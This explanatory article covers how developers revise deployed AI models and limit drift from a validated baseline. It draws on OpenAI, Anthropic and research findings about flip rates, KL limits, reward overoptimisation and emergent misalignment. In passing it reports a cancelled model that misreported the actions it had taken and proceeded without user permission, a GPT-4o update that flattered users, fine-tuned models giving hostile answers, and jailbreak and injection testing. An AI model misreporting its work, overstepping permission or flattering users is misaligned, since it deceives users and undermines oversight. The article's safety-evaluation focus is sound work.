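# Revising deployed AI models in stages and limiting their drift from a validated baseline

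## What revising a deployed model involves

A deployed AI model is one that people already use, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, or a program that flags suspicious brain scans for a specialist. Developers rarely leave such a model unchanged. They retrain it, reword the standing instructions it runs under, or change the software around it, any of which can alter its behavior. A revision can come within weeks of release. OpenAI put a model called GPT-6 Luna into the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and followed it with a revised version dated 29 October, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

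A developer tests a model before releasing it, and the results apply only to the version tested. After a revision, only some of those results still hold, and the developer cannot tell which without testing again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long avoided this problem by approving only "locked" medical algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and by reviewing each update separately. But Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that a locked algorithm cannot improve from the data its own use produces.

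### One turn of the cycle

V0 is the validated baseline, a version that has passed a full evaluation and serves as the fixed point of comparison. Vt is the current version, which most users get, after t revisions. C is a candidate, a proposed revision that has not yet replaced Vt. V0 and Vt are the same when V0 enters service, but they differ once the developer accepts a revision. Drift is the difference in behaviour between Vt and V0.

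In each cycle, the developer builds C, tests it offline (on stored prompts, without users), lets a limited number of users try it, and then decides whether to accept it. If accepted, C becomes the current version. Otherwise, users stay on Vt or return to it. V0 does not change in either case.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually concrete account of these steps, written days after the company withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI builds a candidate by fine-tuning a pre-trained base model on example responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's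 published statement of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects the result.

Staff test many small adjustments to this training separately, then combine them into one candidate. The combination is a new object, and good results for the parts do not guarantee a good result for the whole. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update was that changes which had each looked beneficial alone may have produced the flattery together. So the tests that matter most are those on C itself. In May 2025 OpenAI listed these:

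- Offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats them as a proxy for how useful the model will be to people.
- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk with C at length and judge whether its answers feel helpful and respectful. They are looking for faults that automated tests miss.
- Safety evaluations check C against a minimum standard, mostly on harms that a malicious user might try to cause. They also cover high-stakes conversations, for instance about suicide or health.
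- For models that may be at the frontier of capability, OpenAI checks whether a release could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Red teams, people who attack the model to find its weaknesses, work on these models from inside and outside the company.
- A small A/B test comes once OpenAI believes that C is an improvement. An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions, say 1 user in 100 to C and the rest to Vt, and compares the groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

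Not all of these checks could stop a launch. OpenAI's blocking evaluations mainly covered malicious use, while it used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to treating problems with deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some candidate models before launch.

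The number of published tests has grown since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for the October 2026 update, has sections on users under 18, simulated mental-health conversations, errors in cases that users had flagged, obedience to restrictions, and deception of users. Publishing a score is still a weaker commitment than withholding a release when the score is bad.

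OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on an earlier update, shows how the company weighs conflicting results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the model it was to replace, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. In online testing with users, OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses on the same subject. It released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. An accept-or-revert rule fixed before the results came in would have determined which finding took precedence.

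Some candidate models are never released. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model planned for October 2026. The model was less prone to laziness than before, but it was also less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission.

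### What a developer can revise

A developer can revise a deployed model by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The developer can also change the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the reasoning effort (how long the model works before it answers), the safety filters that screen inputs and outputs, and the surrounding software that manages tools and conversation history. All of these changes count as revisions because people use the whole system rather than the weights alone.

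Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had direct evidence of this in spring 2026, when three changes made its coding assistant Claude Code worse without altering the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes all three. One lowered the default reasoning effort, which most users left unchanged. Another added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one coding-related evaluation by 3%. The third introduced a software bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model, and removes lines one at a time to see what each does.

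Safety filters need a little more care, because developers often test models without them. OpenAI ran its August 2026 safety evaluations without filters to see what the model itself would do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse than its predecessor on disallowed sexual content, and OpenAI relied on a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic material from users. If OpenAI later loosened that safeguard, users could receive different output even though the model's score would stay the same.

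Test results also depend on the model's settings. OpenAI tests safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because most use happens there, and dangerous capabilities at the highest, to find the upper limit. A score therefore describes the weights at a particular setting, with or without filters. The product name doesn't reliably identify the version or its configuration. In August 2026, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once, the July version in OpenAI's coding and work products and the August version in ChatGPT. To specify Vt, a developer needs the product, the date and the full configuration.

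### Staying put or moving

Researchers who study repeated choices under uncertainty distinguish exploitation, which means using the option known to work, from exploration, which means trying others to learn whether they are better. Here exploitation means serving Vt, while exploration means evaluating C and exposing some users to it, and neither strategy is the safe default.

A developer that leaves a deployed model unchanged for the sake of stability also leaves its known faults in place. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. This is the company's own figure, but if it is roughly right, the October version would have given 20 to 35 inadequate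 answers in such conversations for every 100 given by the previous version, from August.

A model's performance can also fall without any change to the model, because the population it serves changes. Feng and colleagues write performance as m(f, Pt), where f is the model and Pt is that population at time t. By May 2025, many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it had seen much less of a year earlier. Attackers adapt too, and OpenAI has strengthened the attacks in its robustness tests to include improved methods of inserting hostile instructions into the material a model reads. A year-old validation may not cover these newer uses and attacks.

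Updating a model can also worsen properties that the developer had already checked. One of OpenAI's tests for users under 18 concerns emotional reliance, roughly whether the model encourages a teenager to depend on it too much. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives scores of 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.734 for its replacement, GPT-6 Luna, where higher is better. OpenAI builds these tests from hard cases, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The drop is still large, and it came in an update that improved factual accuracy on nearly every measure.

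Not every revision is meant to benefit users. Feng and colleagues note that drug and device makers have sometimes changed products to extend patents, or to make competitors compare their own products with one that keeps changing. Feng and colleagues therefore designed their approval policies to account for manufacturers who propose harmful changes.

### Margins and errors

"No worse than before" needs a number. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss on a measure that still counts as no worse. Feng and colleagues use it to define an acceptable update. Write m_k(V) for the score of version V on measure k, with higher scores better, and ε_k for the margin on that measure. Replacing V with C is acceptable if

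m_k(C) ≥ m_k(V) − ε_k for every k, and m_k(C) > m_k(V) for at least one k.

One example is ContaCT, software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It catches 87% of true cases and correctly clears 89% of the rest. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points on each measure. A candidate that catches 85.5% and clears 91% is then acceptable, but one that catches 84% and clears 95% is not, because a large improvement on one measure does not make up for an excessive loss on the other. Choosing the margins requires a judgement about harm, since the formula does not determine them.

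Developers can only estimate the true scores from a finite test, so a rule can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means keeping a candidate that is worse than the margin allows. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, the rule keeps an average of 5 out of every 100 such candidates. False rejection means turning down a candidate that is good enough, and a rate of 20% means that the rule rejects an average of 20 out of every 100 good candidates. If the test size is fixed, reducing one error rate increases the other.

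The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that an unlimited number of test questions would give. For the 29 October version of GPT-6 Luna, Infobae reports a standard error of about 0.97 points on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of mental-health situations. The score had fallen 3.05 points, from 51.73 to 48.68. If the earlier score had a similar standard error and the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.4 points. The fall is a little over twice that, so it is probably real. Halving a standard error takes about four times as many test questions.

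In safety reports, OpenAI says that a model performs "comparably" to its predecessor when it finds no statistically significant difference. This is a weaker claim than non-inferiority, and a noisier test makes it easier to meet. For example, if C scores 5 points below Vt and the difference has a standard error of 3 points, the gap falls within the usual threshold of about two standard errors, so the models count as comparable. Yet the test provides no evidence that the loss is under 2 points, and the best estimate of the loss is still 5 points.

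### Three separate questions

Discussions of model updates often conflate three questions: how far one revision may move from the current version (Vt), how far all revisions together may move from the baseline (V0), and when the developer may declare a new V0. The answers can differ even for a single release. Infobae reports that the 29 October GPT-6 Luna made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. If the August model is V0 and the 7 October version is Vt (OpenAI does not use these labels), the 29 October candidate is less accurate than Vt but more accurate than V0. The two October GPT-6 models show a similar pattern on resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks, conversations in which an attacker keeps adjusting the approach until the model complies. 华尔街见闻 reports that both models beat GPT-5.6 Sol and scored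 slightly below their September versions, although the ranges of uncertainty in the September comparison largely overlap.

A developer who wants to prevent both gradual decline and abrupt changes needs to limit both the size of each revision and the total drift from V0. If only single revisions are limited, and each may lose up to 2 points against the version before it, five revisions may lose 10. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. If only the total is limited, so that every version must stay within a distance D of V0, one revision can still jump by as much as 2D, from one edge of the permitted range to the opposite edge. For example, answers could go from almost too curt to almost too long, which users would find abrupt even though both versions are within bounds.

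Declaring a new baseline resets the drift to zero without changing the model. If the developer does this at every release, V0 and Vt are always the same, and the limit on total drift never restricts any change. But if the developer never does it, each new version is compared with an increasingly old model. OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations behind to free computing capacity, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* gives 23 December 2026 as the day GPT-5.6 Sol leaves ChatGPT, less than five months after the August version arrived.

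A developer can retire a model from public service without deleting it. To measure drift, the developer has to keep V0 in working order and run it through today's tests alongside C, because it can't rely on V0's old scores. OpenAI warns that results in its earlier reports are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and test sets change. Recorded scores can also be wrong. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected the published health-test scores of GPT-6 Astra after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation.

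## Measuring and limiting how far one revision moves

A developer has to choose how to measure the distance between a candidate C and the current version Vt before limiting it. Researchers mostly use KL divergence, which compares the two versions' output probabilities, or the share of test items that Vt gets right and C gets wrong. Developers' release reports mostly compare evaluation scores. The same revision can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

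### KL divergence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities that two models give to an output x. Then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum is zero if the two models agree completely, and it grows when p often produces outputs that are unlikely under q. It is measured in nats, named after the natural logarithm. The divergence adds up token by token over an answer, so a 500-token reply can have a large total even if the models differ only slightly at each token.

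KL is easy to compute because a developer can use any stored prompts without knowing the right answers. But it doesn't account for the consequences of a change in probability. On a question with two options, Vt might give 51% to the right one and 49% to the wrong one, while C reverses these figures. The divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but a model that always gives its likelier answer now gets the question wrong. If C raises the right answer from 60% to 95% on another such question, the divergence is 0.56 nats, about 700 times as much, but the user sees the same correct answer as before.

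KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. Suppose Vt adds a warning to 1% of its answers on some subject, and C never does but otherwise matches Vt. KL(C ‖ Vt) is then only about 0.01 nats, while KL(Vt ‖ C) is infinite because C gives zero probability to answers that Vt sometimes gives. Training usually limits KL(C ‖ Vt), so a rare but valuable behavior can disappear while barely increasing the measured divergence.

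### Negative flips

A negative flip is a test item that Vt got right and C gets wrong. Suppose C raises accuracy on 1,000 questions from 80% to 82%:

| | C right | C wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vt right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Vt wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The score moved by only 2 points, but 120 answers changed between right and wrong. The revised model is worse for a user who depends on the 50 answers that went from right to wrong (negative flips). The number of negative flips cannot be determined from the totals, because the same two scores could occur with anywhere from 0 to 180 of them.

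Papers define the flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of flips by all test items, which gives 5% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the items the old model got right, which gives 50/800, or 6.25%. The two figures differ more when the old model was less accurate, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a flip rate.

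Some flips occur even when the developer intends no change. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 whose training differed only in the random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images without changing the score.

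Language models show the same pattern, sometimes more strongly. Sheng and Lu compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but it missed 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it missed only 31 (2.6%) of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Some of the MMLU-Pro losses are probably questions that Qwen2.5 had guessed correctly by luck, because the models had to answer without reasoning first and Qwen2.5 was right only about 42% of the time. The number of negative flips can't exceed the number of errors C makes, so a much stronger model would have less room for them on either test.

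Counting flips from one answer per question is also crude, because a model that samples its answers may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times and applied a test that therapists use to judge whether a patient's change exceeds measurement error. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, single answers missed 42% of the questions on which the success rate had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they did show were noise. For Qwen, whose score rose 2.8 points, the ten-answer method found 306 questions reliably better and 254 reliably worse. The 254 figure is less certain than it looks, since shuffling the version labels at random could produce as many as 299.

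Counting negative flips requires a known correct answer, and it misses some changes that users would notice. If Vt chose wrong option A and C chooses wrong option B, neither the score nor the flip rate changes. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) count such cases separately in *MUSCLE*, arguing that people learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes. Flip rates on ordinary inputs also don't measure resistance to attacks. A candidate can still answer correctly wherever Vt did on those inputs and yet be easier to fool. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that the standard method for reducing flips was not designed to prevent this.

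Revisions outside the model's weights also cause flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures flips query by query after a developer replaces only the retriever, the search component that finds documents for a model to read. The new retriever can rank documents better on average and still fail to retrieve the one a particular query needed.

### Comparing a set of scores

A set of evaluation scores can cover qualities that have no answer key, such as tone or willingness to refuse. The non-inferiority margins from the previous section apply to these scores. But each score is an average, with the same weakness as the 80% and 82% above, and the level of detail depends on how the developer divides the tests. In Cacioli's data, Llama 3.1 gained in economics, law and psychology but lost ground in physics, while Qwen3 lost ground in law. A release report with one MMLU-Pro score would show only that both models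 improved. Scores for each subject would also show the losses, which might lead a physics teacher to prefer Llama 3.1's predecessor and a lawyer to prefer Qwen3's.

Splitting the scores further makes each test smaller and noisier, and it cannot detect changes in behaviour that no test covers. For a real revision, it therefore makes sense to use all three measures: KL to find prompts on which the model has moved, flips to see which successes it lost, and scores to judge qualities that have no answer key.

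### Training a candidate to keep old successes

Researchers began trying to prevent flips before chatbots were common, and their first motive was human trust. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes experiments in which people made 150 decisions with advice from a classifier. After the 75th decision, the researchers replaced a classifier that was right 80% of the time with one that was right 85% of the time. Teams did better if the new version was compatible with the errors people had learned to expect. They did worse if the more accurate classifier introduced new kinds of error, because what people had learned about when to rely on the old version was now wrong.

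According to *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), the remedy from this line of work was a training objective with an extra penalty for mistakes the previous version did not make. This objective involves a trade-off between compatibility and accuracy, which later methods are meant to reduce.

Yan and colleagues started from distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one's outputs. Plain distillation copies the old model's mistakes along with its successes. Their variant, focal distillation, adds this term to the usual training loss:

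Σ [ a + b · 1(old model right on item i) ] · distance(new output i, old output i)

Here a is a small pull towards the old model on every item, and b is an additional pull on items the old model got right. When used to retrain an image classifier of the same design, this method reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving more weight during training to the items the old model got right, without imitating its outputs, reduced flips only to 5.72%. Averaging many separately trained models gave the lowest rate, 1.70%, but required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million.

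*MUSCLE*, by researchers mostly at Apple, carried the idea over to language models. When they moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, stayed at about 73%, but 10.27% of all items flipped from right to wrong. They then trained a "compatibility adapter", a small set of extra weights on top of the new model. Training pulled the adapted model's probabilities towards those of the new model on tokens the adapted model predicted correctly, and towards those of the old model on all other tokens. This reduced flips by about 40%, to 6.1% of items.

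That figure may partly reflect better accuracy, because the adapter also raised accuracy from 73% to nearly 80%, and a model with fewer errors has fewer opportunities to flip. The benefit mostly vanished when the new model was already much better than the old. Between two versions of Microsoft's small Phi models, the adapter slightly increased flips on HellaSwag. Between an earlier pair, the old version solved just 3% of the arithmetic problems, so there was little reason to imitate it, and the adapter lowered accuracy by 3 points while removing almost no flips.

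Newer work comes closer to setting a limit on how many correct answers a revision may lose. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) concerns models that answer questions about images and need to learn to decline unanswerable ones. Such models may also start declining questions they used to answer correctly. The method leaves the answering model unchanged, adds only the option to abstain, and sets the threshold for abstaining by counting lost correct answers on held-out images. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) examines why revised image classifiers lose correct answers. If the gap between the right label and its nearest rival is narrow, a slight shift in the model's decision boundary is enough to flip even a confident answer, so the training tries to preserve that gap.

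Sheng and Lu tried a simpler method. They kept both versions running and sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old one. For one update of Google's Gemma, this repaired 29% of the flips on a set of 164 programming problems and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems. For one Qwen update on school arithmetic, routing by a KL signal caught 27% of the flips but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right. Sheng and Lu chose their risk signals after seeing the results, so a developer should expect somewhat worse results in practice.

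### Why short steps are safer

These methods all deal with particular test items. Reinforcement learning offers a more general argument for changing a little at a time, which goes back to Sham Kakade and John Langford's conservative policy iteration of 2002. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a chatbot's actions are its replies. Kakade and Langford considered a mixture in which C, at every turn, gives the new policy's reply with probability α and Vt's reply otherwise.

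Suppose each conversation has T turns and is scored at the end. For each turn, consider the expected gain from using the new reply at that turn only and leaving everything else to Vt. Let G be the sum of these gains over the T turns. The developer can estimate G because it depends on situations that already arise with Vt. C uses the new reply a fraction α of the time, so its gain is about αG.

This estimate fails if C has already given a new reply earlier in the conversation, which may then have gone somewhere Vt would never have taken it. New replies that were good in the old situations may be bad there. For this to cause harm at turn t, C must have departed from Vt at some earlier turn, with probability at most α(t − 1), and must depart again now, with probability α. The chance of both is at most α²(t − 1). If ε is the most that the new policy's reply at one turn can be expected to add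 to or take from the final score, each such error costs at most 2ε: the developer expected +ε and got −ε. Adding up over the turns gives

score of C ≥ score of Vt + αG − εT(T − 1)α²

The gain is proportional to the step α, and the possible loss is proportional to α² because a loss requires two departures. With T = 10, ε = 0.1 and G = 0.9, the guaranteed change is 0.9α − 9α². It is highest at α = 5%, where C is sure to gain at least 0.0225, and falls to zero at α = 10%. At α = 20%, the score could fall by as much as 0.18 in the worst case, though C might well improve.

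Giving C to 5% of users differs from mixing replies within a conversation because each user gets one version throughout. The average score then changes in proportion to the share of users who get C, whether C is better or worse.

In 2015, John Schulman and colleagues extended the result from mixtures to any new policy in trust region policy optimization (TRPO). They replaced α² with the largest KL divergence from the old policy in any situation. This works because, for small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Reversing a 52–48 split, for example, is twice as large a shift as reversing the 51–49 split above and gives four times the divergence, 0.0032 nats. The possible loss therefore grows in proportion to the KL divergence, while the gain grows only with its square root.

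In practice TRPO limits the average KL, since the exact bound allows only tiny steps. The bound would be even looser for a chatbot when each token counts as an action, because a 500-token reply makes T(T − 1) about 250,000. So the theory doesn't give a usable limit for revising a language model, but it does explain why a developer who doubles the step should expect more than double the risk.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, let a new policy depart from the old one only where there are plenty of records from the old policy. Where the records leave too much uncertainty, the new policy copies the old one. The paper assumes the developer has only a fixed set of these records and cannot try anything new. A bank might have 40,000 records of conversations about lost cards and 15 about the death of an account holder. It would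 revise its replies about lost cards and leave its replies about deaths unchanged.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the earlier method's sharp line between safe and uncertain cases with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty rises, which permits more improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) covers cases where nobody has the old policy in explicit form, for instance because human staff were making the decisions. It estimates the policy from records of those decisions and shows that a guarantee still holds. The experiments behind this work use simulated tasks such as navigating a grid. Applying these methods to a chatbot would require deciding which conversations are alike enough to count as the same situation, and the guarantee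 would depend on that decision.

### The KL penalty and overoptimisation

Developers limit the step inside training as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well on the reward model. Training usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the version from which this stage of training started:

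adjusted reward = reward − β · ln( probability of the answer under the new model / probability under the reference )

An answer ten times as likely under the new model as under the reference incurs a penalty of 2.3β. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the answers are sampled from the model in training, so the average penalty is β times KL(new ‖ reference). This direction of the KL divergence gives only a small penalty for dropping a rare habit.

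The KL penalty discourages divergence but doesn't cap it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used β = 0.0001 in their experiments for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. At that setting, a divergence of 200 nats lowers the reward by only 0.02 points, and their models did diverge that much. A developer who wants a firm limit has to measure KL divergence during training and stop when it reaches the limit.

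Training needs a stopping point because the reward model only approximates what people want. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how overoptimisation usually unfolds. The reward model's score keeps rising, while quality as people would judge it improves for a while and then declines. Researchers can rarely afford enough human judgements to trace the whole curve, so they simulate them. A large "gold" reward model stands in for the human judges, and a much smaller one, trained on the gold model's preferences, supplies the score used in training.

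Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used this set-up in 2022 and plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For one simple form of optimisation, which samples several answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, they fitted a curve of the form d(a − bd). If true quality is d(1 − 0.1d), for example, it rises to 2.5 at d = 5 (25 nats) and falls back to zero at d = 10 (100 nats). At d = 2, the model has moved 4 nats, 16% of the KL distance to the peak, but already has 64% of the benefit. During training, the developer sees only the reward model's score, which is still climbing at d = 10.

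The curve has the same shape as the step-size bound, but for a different reason. The bound assumes that the score is right and concerns good estimates that stop applying in new situations. In overoptimisation, the score itself becomes misleading because the new model produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

### Starting each round from the last model

One remedy is to repeat the whole process. The developer collects new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrains the reward model to cover them, and trains the language model again. Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds and compared ways of choosing the starting point. Their language model was small, with 410 million parameters. The reward models had 70 million and 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion.

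The most reliable choice was to restart from the original model each round and carry forward only the preference data. In the first round, gold reward collapsed below zero once KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, with all the data from earlier rounds combined, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

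Starting each round from the latest model was the least reliable option. The KL penalty was measured from that model, so it began each round at zero even though the model was already far from the original. Models that had overoptimised in the second round did not recover, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that selected data in the same way but restarted from the original model improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to long training, which had made the model's answers so uniform that further training had little to select from.

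One compromise was to start each round from weights partway between the previous round's starting weights and its result. This method improved steadily but could not correct the worst runs. It did better with the larger reward model, so the ranking of methods may change at greater scale. Returning to the original model also has a drawback, because each round has to relearn what the previous one achieved. For deployed models, a KL limit means little unless the reference model is named. The next section discusses how to choose that reference.

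### Does a small step mean a small change in behaviour?

The step-size theory covers only one score. Developers also want a model that has moved only a little to do everything else much as before, but the evidence that it will is mixed.

The best evidence that KL divergence from the original model predicts forgetting comes from *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks to see what it had forgotten. Some runs used reinforcement learning and others used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the model forgot much less with reinforcement learning. A curve based on the KL divergence, measured only on prompts from the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation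 in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy task with images of digits.

In the toy task, the size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. In some runs the weights changed a lot and the model forgot little, while in others the reverse happened. Changing only a few parameters is therefore poor evidence that a revision is minor. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to the source of its examples. The model trains on answers it already gives and makes some of them more frequent, while supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards text it would never have written. They did not test frontier models, and they say they cannot explain why KL on one task should predict forgetting on others.

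*Retaining by Doing* (2025) looked for the same relationship and found a weaker one. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and the loss on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 27% of the variation. Each KL estimate came from only 100 examples, which may have weakened the correlation.

In Sheng and Lu's data on individual prompts, a symmetrical relative of KL separated flips from non-flips almost perfectly on MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly. This is close to a tautology, since the answer cannot change unless the probabilities do. Across all the questions, including those the old model had got wrong, the separation was much poorer (0.67 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), presumably because a wrong answer that becomes right moves the probabilities just as much. On harder mathematics and on programming,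 KL often helped to predict flips, but the best signal varied from one update to the next.

An average can also hide a large change on rare prompts, which matters more for safety. Suppose a certain kind of question makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts, and C gives a harmful answer to it 20% of the time, up from 0.1%. A change that large requires a divergence of at least 0.88 nats on those questions, but that minimum adds less than 0.001 nats to the average over all prompts. A developer could therefore miss the change even with a strict limit on average KL.

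In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure better indicates how general the effect was. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. A developer who inspected only the code could not have told the two datasets apart.

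The effect also occurs in large models and after small updates. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest kind of weight change in common use. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the matrix itself.

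These results show that a narrow dataset or a small number of trained parameters does not guarantee a narrow change. They only partly weaken the case for KL, because a model that has begun to give hostile answers has by definition moved a long way on the questions that elicit them. But the developer has to measure KL on those questions, and the training task gives little indication of which ones they are. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some help in identifying them. The damage was broad but uneven across the test questions, and the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards.

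Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model treats bad training examples as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating, and then writes like that author everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent such an author. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The result comes from only one model, but if it holds for others, developers could monitor those directions during training instead of guessing which test questions would reveal misalignment.

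The percentages also depend on how answers are scored. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate shifted substantially when different judges or thresholds scored the same answers. A single rate can also fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The direction of the effect is well established, but a developer who sets a limit such as "under 2% misaligned" should also specify the judge.

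Revisions usually go wrong in more ordinary ways, such as improving some skills while weakening others. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was good at coding and reasoning but wrote worse prose than some of its predecessors. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I think we just screwed that up," Futurism reported. He said OpenAI had chosen to put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning and coding, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another." He added that later GPT-5 models would "hopefully" write much better than GPT-4.5, an older model.

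GPT-5.2 shows the weakness of judging a revision by the scores its developer was trying to raise, although it was a full release and so doesn't test whether small steps are safe. Futurism notes that the launch material stressed coding and spreadsheets and hardly mentioned writing. Altman's account doesn't include a measurement of how much the writing worsened, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the decline would have exceeded a reasonable margin. A margin on prose quality would have required OpenAI to score the old and new models' writing side by side before release.

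## Which version a candidate must be compared with

Suppose a developer accepts any candidate that scores no more than 2 points below the current version, and each revision is 1 point worse than the one before. Ignoring noise, every revision passes, and after ten revisions the model is 10 points below the validated baseline. If the developer compares candidates with the baseline instead, the first two revisions pass and the third fails because it is 3 points below the baseline.

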